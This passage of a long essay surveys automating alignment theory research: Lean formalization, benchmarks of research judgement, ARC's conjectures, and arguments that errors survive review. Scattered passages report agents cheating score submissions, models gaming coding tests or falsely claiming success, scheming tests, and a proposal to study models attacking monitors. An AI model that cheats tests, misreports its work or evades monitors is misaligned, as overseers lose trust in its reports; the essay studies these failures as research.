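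Neither Clark nor EconoTimes reports which of Kollár's conditions appear in the Lean statements, who did the audit, or whether anyone outside Resolution reviewed the code. But FrenzyMath reports that its Poincaré proof passed comparator, the tool that checks a solution against a separately written statement. In November, the Xena Project noted that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-generated Lean code.

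An outside check would be easier here than for the trust project, because the correct statement is in the literature. Any algebraic geometer who reads Lean could compare the Lean statement with it, without needing Resolution to explain it. People who want to know why the theorem is true can also read human explanations. For example, the 2025 lecture notes *Resolution of singularities for the dynamical mathematician* have one section on why the proof works and another on how.

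On December 6, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) made public, in *Resolutions*, a proof for which no such literature exists. Someone who wished to remain anonymous had sent them Lean code for resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, which Hironaka's theorem does not cover. The code has about 4.5 million lines and took several days to compile. A language model wrote explanations of some of the code's results, but Bhatt and Kollár had only skimmed them and did not guarantee that they were correct or matched the code. Learning theorists do not need this result, since their parameters are real numbers. But mathematicians who want to understand it have much less material to work from than Resolution's agents had for Hironaka's proof.

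### Using the library

Since nobody doubted Hironaka's theorem, Resolution could have entered it in Lean as an axiom and let its agents use it without proving it. That might have been sensible for a single application, but someone could state the axiom slightly too strongly and make it false. A full formalization removes this risk and also provides definitions and lemmas for related theorems. The more often people and agents use them, the easier the expense is to justify.

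A library needs more checking than a single theorem does. As with Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem, poor definitions inside a proof may not cast doubt on the result, but they cause trouble for anyone who builds on the code. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, treats verifying one result and building a library as separate goals, and most of its advice is for mathematicians who want to verify their own results rather than contribute polished code to Mathlib.

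Axiom Math's own library shows this difference. In November the company released a Lean formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. The Lean version has some 16 million lines, according to Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Axiom Math's *Stacks Project in Lean* divides the library into code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards, and agents' code that nobody has yet reviewed in this way. Lean has checked the proofs in both parts.

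The refactoring suggests that Resolution also wanted reusable code. In the post that Clark quotes, Resolution says it has used the library "to extend parts of singular learning theory" and to automate more of the theory, for example to understand sampling better. This is some evidence that the code is reusable, at least by the people and agents who wrote it. Neither Clark nor EconoTimes describes a specific new theorem or compares how long such work takes with and without the library.

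Nobody can work out a full resolution for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers estimate λ near the trained parameters by sampling. They let the parameters move at random, with settings of higher loss less likely, and record how much the loss rises on average. If the probability of a setting is proportional to e^(−N × loss) for some large number N, the average rise multiplied by N is close to λ. For the loss w², the average rise is 1/(2N), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, it is 1/(4N), so λ is 1/4. In a large network, the random movement may miss important directions and give a wrong estimate. Theorems about when sampling works could help researchers decide which estimates to trust.

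Resolution's larger goal is to shape how models learn, which it calls "patterning". To get from Hironaka's theorem to that goal, even with a perfect theory of sampling, researchers would have to measure λ accurately in large networks, connect its value to behavior people care about, and find changes to training that produce the behavior they want. EconoTimes notes that Resolution did not report a test showing that a model had become safer. Resolution expects to publish more work linking the formalization to singular learning theory in the coming months. To demonstrate a gain in alignment, it would have to use the theory to change how a model is trained and show that the model then behaves better in new situations than one trained without the theory.

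## Tests of research judgement

Resolution formalized Hironaka's theorem because its researchers expected to need it. Lean could check the proof, but a proof checker can't be used to judge whether a theorem is worth proving. People decided what to prove, both here and in the project on logical inductors. In 2026 several teams tried to measure how well models make such choices. Models did little better than guessing in one test but beat experts in two others. Much of the difference comes from how each team defined a good choice.

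### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic and two other organizations had pitched to research fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 drafted 80 new proposals, which the team cut to three with the model's help. One of these proposals was to test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more effectively after reading transcripts of its own earlier interactions with that system.

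Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the 135 proposals on a scale from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a pair if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both after the discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

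To estimate how well people would do, the team compared each answer with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The scores agreed with the answers 77 percent of the time. The 19 models scored between 41 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60 percent (Fable 5). General ability made little difference. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, got 56 percent, while the much stronger Opus 5 got 51 percent.

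These scores are imprecise. A model that guessed would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8, so it would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. Fable 5's 60 percent, or 55 pairs, is at the edge of this range. A single guessing model would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time, but if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do so about 52 percent of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal.

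The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less likely to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the gap is between about 4 and 31 points. The team would need about 370 pairs to halve the error in a model's score.

There is also some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing. It scored 48 percent when set to reason briefly and 60 percent at its highest setting. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69 percent, which guessing would rarely produce. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, Fable 5 got only about four right of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often based their choice on that. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy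 on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

### How good a standard is expert opinion?

The researchers often disagreed with one another. The table shows how often a researcher agreed with someone in the other discussion pair about which of two proposals for the same question was better.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
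| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion by itself did not make researchers agree more with colleagues outside their pair. Only the strongly confident preferences, less than a fifth of the total, matched clearly more often than chance. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement further. The 92 pairs are therefore relatively easy cases, and a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would handle the close calls a research group has to make.

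Baig and colleagues also analyzed transcripts of the discussions. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments could settle the disagreements about facts, but not how much novelty should count.

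Noise in the answers also limits how high even a perfect judge could score. Suppose each researcher independently identifies the better proposal with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A model that was always right would therefore match the researchers' answers only about 87 percent of the time. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers, so a model's score also depends heavily on whether it shares their preferences.

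In the main test, the models had to predict one researcher's preference. When the team asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 percent, while Fable 5's stayed at 60.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the people could discuss their views and the models could not. A researcher behind the test replied that a model can make better use of reasoning time than of a staged discussion, but agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 had reasoned briefly and without web search, so the people and the model may not have given considered opinions.

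A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the test provides no evidence of whether the researchers' preferences predict which ones would succeed.

### Tests in which an experiment decides

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring results instead of opinions. It defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but tests only the last two. Each of its eight tasks is a fixed problem in AI research and development. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. This keeps programming skill from affecting the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

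Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two on each, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, reaching the experts' score with less than half of the experimental computing. With only eight tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. Its runs cost about one thirtieth as much as the experts'.

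The speed of progress depends on the measure. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But Sherburn found no acceleration when measuring progress by the final score models reach, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. A small gain in score can correspond to a large gain in efficiency when extra computing raises scores slowly. For example, if each doubling of computing adds five points, a model ten points ahead is four times as efficient.

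Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. They then tried again, with access to one another's results.

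The score is based on how much of the gap to perfect behavior a method closes. If a model resists 40 percent of attacks before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The team took the geometric mean of the results on each failure's three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

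For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team trained models with the researchers' methods. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities.

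Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. But the methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team excluded the 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs in which it caught an agent cheating, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

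With that many attempts, an agent does not need much judgement. If only 2 percent of its ideas beat the best human one, it would still have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such idea in 150 independent attempts, and the scores would show which one it was. Another experiment supports this interpretation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. The team suggests that agents may no longer need guidance from experts. Alternatively, the starting point may matter little when each idea takes half an hour to test.

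*TasteVal* is better evidence of judgement because a wasted experiment uses up compute and lowers the model's efficiency. But the models in *TasteVal* could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas in *TASTE* they had to judge a whole project in advance.

In both tests that models won, people had also chosen the problem and the measure of success, which was a substantial part of the work. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked toward a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to new situations, so someone had to assemble a varied set of benchmarks that was hard to pass with shortcuts. The team picked well-measured failures partly because nobody can reliably catch an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise.

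### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, separating the choice of question from the choice of method. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This pattern fits the results above, though political economy is far from alignment theory.

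Some researchers judge models against a field's later publications or citations. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *TastyBench* instead ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and tests whether models can predict the ranking.

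Neither standard would suit agent foundations. *IdeaTaste* counts a proposal that the whole field has overlooked as a failure, even if it is better than anything the field published. Citations depend on the size of the field as well as the quality of the work, and few people work on agent foundations, so an excellent definition might gather almost no citations for years.

### Conjectures and definitions

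The test closest to a theorist's work involves guessing theorems. LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, collected 61 main theorems from 12 papers in algebra, geometry, combinatorics and statistics. They had a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, remove each theorem and its proof and summarize the rest of the paper under six headings. The same model then conjectured the missing theorem from all or part of this summary, without web search. Another model, Gemma, scored each of the 793 conjectures from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the original theorem.

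| Information supplied | Average match |
|---|---|
| All six parts | 0.607 |
| Everything except the conditions | 0.520 |
| Only the objects under study | 0.457 |
| Only the conditions | 0.348 |

The objects were the most useful part on their own, while removing the conditions from a complete summary did the most damage. That makes sense because the objects show what the theorem is about and the conditions narrow down what could be true of them. But the drop from 0.607 to 0.520 when the conditions were removed was not statistically significant after the team corrected for comparing six such removals.

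Gemma also rated the conjectures for quality, meaning whether they were clear, plausible, potentially useful and relevant to the hidden theorem. With all six parts, the average quality rating was 0.931, compared with 0.607 for matching the theorem. A model can therefore write a respectable conjecture more easily than it can find the hidden theorem. Nobody checked whether the conjectures were true. The quality ratings are also uncertain, because on 15 separate conjectures Gemma's ratings correlated only moderately with a mathematician's and were on average 0.16 higher.

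A high rating for quality isn't enough, because a conjecture can be rated highly and still be false. The conjecture about natural latents that Opus 5 refuted was precise and closely related to Lorell's theorem, so it might well have scored highly.

The models in this test also had a lot of help. An audit flagged possible clues to the theorem in 58 of the 61 summaries. The team edited those summaries and kept them in the test, but some clues are hard to remove because authors choose their definitions with a theorem in mind. One of the papers defines a "reduced relative Gröbner basis", a tool for calculating with polynomials, and proves that there is exactly one in each case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro conjectured the same. Mathematicians routinely ask whether a newly defined object exists and is unique, so this was a natural guess given the definition.

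Another test, LMCA, is closer in subject to alignment theory. It contains more than a thousand conceptual arguments from decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, according to Todd (2026) in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Like *TASTE*, it uses expert ratings as the standard. Todd considers research taste and conceptual reasoning among the few abilities that might be improving more slowly than average, but still expects them to improve fast. A model that can spot a weak argument about decision theory would be useful to an alignment theorist, but spotting weak arguments is a different task from deciding what to define or prove.

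None of these tests measures how well models choose definitions, conjectures or theorems in alignment theory. Someone could build a small test from questions that theorists have since answered. For example, a model could be given the two definitions of trust that Dorst and colleagues compared, and have to pick the one that supports their theorem about letting an expert decide. A proof and a counterexample would settle the answer, so grading would not depend on anyone's opinion. But there are few such cases, and models may remember the published ones from training. The test would also miss part of what makes a definition good, because a definition can support a theorem without describing the kind of trust people need to have in an AI.

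## Which parts of theoretical work can be handed over

A theorist can delegate a proof to a model with poor research judgement, as long as a person has chosen the statement and Lean can check the proof. Several people have based larger plans for automating alignment research on this fact. They disagree mostly about how much of the field is like proving a given statement and how much is like choosing one.

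### Automating what people can evaluate

In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the alignment research best suited to automation is the kind people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and that researchers could then use this automated work to help automate the rest. He starts from the premise that work is easier to automate when people can evaluate it. Developers can train a model directly on the results of an evaluation, or try different setups without training and keep whatever works. If the evaluation is poor, a model may learn to cheat it, or people may not know how to judge the output.

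One objection is that people have always evaluated research by reading it, so reading should be enough for human-level work. Human researchers could only solve alignment by themselves if they could recognize a solution. Carlsmith answers that someone who reads a colleague's paper also knows something about the colleague, who is usually trying to get the right answer. Readers have less evidence that a model is trying to get the right answer, so they have to rely more on the paper itself. Formal proof is the extreme case, because comparator checks a proof without any information about who wrote it or why.

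Carlsmith's next premise is that experiments and formal methods can evaluate a large part of alignment research. He contrasts this part, much of which looks like normal science, with conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith concedes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and in *TASTE* researchers agreed with colleagues only about half the time. This disagreement is a reason to start with problems that have measurable answers, and the evidence so far supports that order. When Anthropic researchers gave agents ten alignment failures with benchmark scores, the agents found better methods than experienced researchers did, but nobody has reported a comparable result for conceptual problems.

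The premise that automated experiments will help automate conceptual research has the least support. Agents could run thousands of tests of ways to supervise models, such as having two models debate a claim in front of a human judge. Somebody would then have to decide whether a method that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them, which is itself a conceptual problem. Carlsmith considers failure plausible. He also notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for models to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Both shortages are worse in agent foundations. His argument is a good reason to automate proofs there, but for now it offers little help with definitions.

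### Theory as a filter for false progress

Resolution, the nonprofit that formalized Hironaka's theorem, went further when it launched in June 2026, arguing that working on theory lets researchers automate more than they could with experiments alone. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, gave one reason in an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said theory could move faster than experimental work because a program can check a proof, and models are better at tasks with checkable answers.

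Resolution's other reason is that agents produce more ideas than people can examine, and theory and experiments screen out false progress in different ways. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good, and a filter lets through every good idea and 5 percent of the bad ones. About 50 bad ideas remain, so only one remaining idea in six is good. A second filter of the same quality leaves two or three bad ideas alongside the 10 good ones. This result holds only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If a theorem and an experiment both depend on the same faulty definition of a good outcome, the experiment may not remove any of the bad ideas that the theorem let through.

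Resolution acknowledges that research takes more than proving clearly stated theorems. It suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that models certainly don't have the judgement of the best human researchers. In response, Irving proposes dividing the work. People would "play in definition space", while models would turn the definitions into candidate conjectures, prove or refute them, and run numerical experiments.

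Whether this would be fast enough depends on how hard the definitions are to find. Irving hopes they are fairly shallow, because few people have looked for them and a good mathematical picture of a superintelligent system may not need much advanced mathematics. In that case, researchers could make progress in six months or a year. If alignment instead needs decades of deep theory, faster proofs will not help enough. There is little direct evidence either way. Irving also expects models' weaker abilities, such as intuition and loose planning, to lag behind their ability to write proofs, but not by years, which would make the division of labor temporary.

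The theories in Resolution describe simplified models, so even after a formal proof, another experiment could always make a researcher more confident. Resolution does not argue that a proof can settle whether a real system is safe.

### Faster proofs and the search for definitions

After AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs, did well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, wrote that good enough proof assistants would "supercharge" the field and might make the difference between success and failure. Kosoy added that the field involves more than solving formally stated problems, because much of the work is a search for the right formalization. Proofs are still a critical part of that search, since a theorist proposes a definition, tries to prove that it behaves as intended, and revises it when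 the attempt fails.

Automating proofs could save a theorist more than the time spent on proofs, because it could also speed up the search for definitions. That search goes faster if the theorist can learn within an hour, instead of after a month, that a definition has an absurd consequence. If the search takes as long as before, the benefit is more limited. When proofs take up 40 percent of a project, a model that reduces that time to zero makes the project go only 1.67 times as fast. A participant in the discussion of Kosoy's argument made a similar point, that proof assistants help only until all the bottlenecks are elsewhere.

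Others worried that research on proof assistants would lead to models that reason better in general, and so bring dangerous AI closer. Kosoy thought the benefit would outweigh this effect, but supported only a hypothetical project that would keep its techniques secret, not such work at DeepMind. AI companies have since built strong provers anyway, so theorists now only have to decide whether to use them.

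### A conjecture that took several attempts to state

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* shows how much of the theoretical work can come before any proof. The nonprofit wants to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal structure, so that researchers can predict rare disasters that no test would reveal. This can work only if such explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that they do, at least in mathematics: there is a reason behind every apparently outrageous coincidence. For example, if 11 percent of π's digits turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

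The center turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits so that the output always determines the input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and if a circuit scrambled its bits at random, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. For n = 10, a circuit with only 30 bits, the chance that none of them does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have this property for a simple reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

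The conjecture is that a fast program, the verifier, can recognize such reasons when given a circuit and a short hint. Every circuit with the property has a hint that makes the verifier accept, while 99 percent of random circuits have none. If the figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

The center gave up three earlier versions.

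| Setting | The coincidence | Why the center moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of points and lines | Far more triangles than chance would produce | True, but for an uninteresting reason |
| Circuits with one output bit | The output is always 1 | A verifier can succeed without a hint, and many random circuits always give the same output anyway |
| Circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits | The output is never all zeros | Random circuits of this kind do not behave like random functions |

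In the version with one output bit, a verifier could run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if the output was 1 each time. A circuit that behaved randomly would pass less than once in a million tries. With a suitable choice of random circuits, the conjecture would be true and Lean would accept a proof, but the proof would not explain why any circuit has the property. A model that found this shortcut quickly would help the theorist, who would still have to notice that the explanation is missing and decide what to change.

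The center's list of recent posts in late September 2026 has no announcement that a model has settled any of its conjectures, and nobody reports such a result in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The only published follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), seems to be by a person. It presents a proof that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. The lack of reported results is weak evidence about what models can do, because nobody has published an account of a serious attempt.

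A proof may not exist. The center thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but the same obstacle would probably remain, and a model could search for a proof forever. One reader argued that nobody could disprove the conjecture either, because a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with the property, and the proof that they all have it could serve as the missing hint. Someone replied that this argument covers only counterexamples that people can write down, and that a mathematician might show that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to name such a circuit.

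The most realistic outcome may be a particular verifier that seems to work, which people would have to judge by the evidence for it. The center's experiments offer some support for this outcome, since small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. If a model refuted the conjecture, the center might change its research direction, but only after checking that the refutation did not exploit a mistake in the wording. Fixed definitions are therefore not enough to make a problem suitable for a proof checker.

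### Which of the center's problems a machine could work on

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the rest of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). Some parts of the plan are much readier than others to be handed over to AI models.

| Part of the plan | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimate a network's average behavior from its weights, at least as efficiently as by running it on samples | Many concrete problems, at least one for each type of network |
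| Find structure in the weights and use it to improve the estimates | No nontrivial case that the center fully understands |
| Handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot | A series of bounded technical questions that the center has barely started on |
| Define which behavior is good | Very little recent work |
| Detect good behavior that happens for the wrong reason | No well-defined conjecture |

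The estimation problems suit automation best. Winer gives the small example of estimating how many more whole numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors than an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, sampling projects that 4 percent difference onto all the numbers. Winer's alternative assumes an equal split and adjusts only for the numbers that were checked, which gives a difference of 40 in a billion. This is much closer to the truth. The method never assumes that unchecked cases resemble checked ones, which is important for a network that might behave well only when people test it.

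For a small enough network, people can check an estimate by running the network on very many inputs, and measure how much computing the estimate took. An agent could therefore try thousands of methods and keep the best. The Alignment Research Center has opened a public contest on problems of this kind. But Winer admits that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that follow the rule, so a score for speed and accuracy would not show whether an agent's method follows the rule.

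The center already delegates part of its work. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, its executive director writes that models can increasingly automate the technical research and that the center is hiring someone to lead this effort. The director also warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" with only short-term appeal, and estimates that the center has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

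### Errors that reviewers approve

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. Supporters of automated theory take this argument seriously. Irving coauthored the paper, and Resolution cites it in explaining why its own plan might fail.

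The team distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The team worries about fuzzy tasks for which human judgement is systematically wrong, which makes a reviewer's approval poor evidence that the work is correct.

The program that the team describes requires two such tasks. Its goal is to estimate the probability that the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Researchers can't safely give a system the chance to cause a disaster and see what happens, so they have to run substitute tests. The first task is to judge what the results of these tests imply, and the second is to combine many results into a single estimate. Mistakes in either task can survive review, no matter who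 does the work.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problem, but give several reasons why mistakes by AI would be harder to find. If developers train a model to win reviewers' approval, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Irving compares this to Go, where a program that trains against a weak opponent learns moves that work only against weak opponents. Models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

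Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters when researchers combine results. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a system is scheming, and gives it ten tests. An honest system would pass them all, while a schemer would pass each with probability one half. If the system passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case a schemer would pass every time. The same results then leave about a 9 percent chance of scheming. Treating the tests as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if no single test contained a mistake.

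In most fields, later work would expose an error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because they may discover it only after deploying a system. Irving adds that a failed attempt to make a model more capable produces a weak model, which people eventually notice and fix. A failed attempt at alignment could produce a model that takes control before anyone can fix it.

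The team admits that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they are also common. The team cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train models on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. For example, a model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new test. But people would have to judge the new test to find out whether the skill had carried over, which was the original difficulty. A better theory of how models generalize could avoid this problem, but it does not exist yet.

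The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which models help people supervise them, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, and existing methods cannot properly recombine answers that share sources of error. Beth Barnes discovered an additional weakness of debate in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. When they argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving says nobody has a good solution.

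Researchers can at least measure how well a remedy works by testing it on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, or on completed research that the model has not seen. Theorists could contribute published proofs that turned out to be wrong, such as the first natural latents proof, if the model's training data did not include the correction.

### How far the argument applies to theorems

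The argument barely applies to a proof that Lean has checked, because each step is precise and errors don't accumulate. If an informal proof uses 100 lemmas and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent. In Lean, the kernel checks every lemma and every use of it, so a long proof is hardly less reliable than a short one, and nobody has to estimate how errors in different lemmas might be related.

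Training pressure is still a concern, but it affects the statement rather than the proof. A model that has to prove a false conjecture faces an impossible task, like the models in the coding tests. It can't fake the proof, but it may add an assumption, weaken a definition or misreport what it has proved. If a person writes the statement and comparator checks the proof against it, the model can only fail. Bowkis and colleagues' concerns about what reviewers miss apply in full when the model also writes the statement.

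Results can also share a faulty foundation even if Lean has checked them all. Ten theorems about ideal Bayesian agents may all be correct, but if their shared definition of an agent does not fit trained neural networks, none of them applies to those networks. A researcher who counted them as ten separate reasons for confidence would make the same mistake as the one with the ten tests.

The argument applies fully to the step from a theorem to a real system. Suppose a theorem guarantees safety under three assumptions, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being true of the system. The chance that all three are true, and so that the guarantee applies, is only about 51 percent, however certain the proof is. The 80 percent figures are themselves fuzzy judgements, and the independence is a guess.

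Formal theorems have one advantage that Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss. A formal theorem contains all of its assumptions, either openly or inside its definitions, whereas experimenters often rely on assumptions that nobody has written down. A reader can therefore see which assumptions ten theorems share. This doesn't show whether the assumptions are true, but it reveals some of the shared risks.

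### The steps one at a time

The table sorts the steps by how a theorist can use current models for them. "With a check" means a program or a short, reliable procedure catches most errors. "With close reading" means an expert has to go through the output.

| Step | Delegate it? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find known results | With a check | Open the source and compare its conditions with the problem |
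| Establish that a result is new | Not yet | Search in several ways and ask specialists |
| Choose questions and definitions | Not yet | Make the choice, using models to look for flaws |
| Propose conjectures | With close reading | Decide which ones matter |
| Find counterexamples | With a check | Confirm the example and decide what it leaves of the idea |
| Prove a fixed statement in Lean | With a check | Write or approve the statement |
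| Prove a statement in prose | With close reading | Check every step |
| Translate definitions and statements into Lean | With close reading | Compare each part with its intended meaning |
| Explain a finished proof | With close reading | Rework the argument until they understand it |
| Apply a theorem to a real system | Not yet | Judge the assumptions and combine the evidence |

The evidence is strongest for formal proofs. A model proved Lorell's theorem, a statement in alignment theory that people had failed to prove. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for many problems. Willison reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems it solved in August, and nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. One researcher told Scientific American that colleagues now routinely try GPT on an open problem before anything else. This makes sense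 for a theorist with a precise conjecture, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence about whether the conjecture is true. It may be false, too hard for the model to prove or, as may be the case with the center's conjecture, impossible to prove.

The same magazine describes two quantum cryptography papers that nearly duplicated each other because separate researchers can now ask the same model the same question. Two groups getting the same argument from one model is much weaker evidence than two people finding it independently, which is another reason to read informal proofs closely. Experts can also disagree about whether an informal proof is complete, as they did over one of the six solutions that Feng and colleagues counted as correct.

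Counterexamples, such as Opus 5's refutation of the stronger natural latents conjecture, need less care because a reader can usually verify them without trusting the source. Conjectures come next in difficulty because a plausible one may still be false or useless. A theorist can save time by having a model try to refute each conjecture before reading it, to filter out false ones with easy counterexamples.

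The trust project and the tests of faithfulness are evidence that translation into Lean is not a mechanical task. A model's report that it found no errors in a translation can't replace review by a person who knows what the statement should mean. Explanations of proofs need the same care, because a fluent one may describe a theorem that Lean never checked.

Whether a literature search can be handed over to a model depends on what it finds. A theorist can check a theorem that the model finds, but if it finds nothing, the theorist cannot check whether it missed one.

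People should still choose the definitions for now, mainly because nobody has shown that models do this well, and their near-chance scores on research proposals give little reason for confidence. But theorists can delegate much of the work around a definition. A model can test it on cases with known answers, look for a trivial proof like the one that spoiled the center's one-bit version, and check whether another field already uses it under a different name. These checks can show that a definition is bad, though not that it is the right one, and a person can examine the result of each in minutes or hours.

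The step to real systems can also be handed over in part. Once a researcher has decided that a particular measurement shows whether an assumption holds, agents can run it on many networks and report the numbers. But Bowkis and colleagues found no reliable way to supervise agents in choosing the right measurement or in judging how much confidence all the results together justify.
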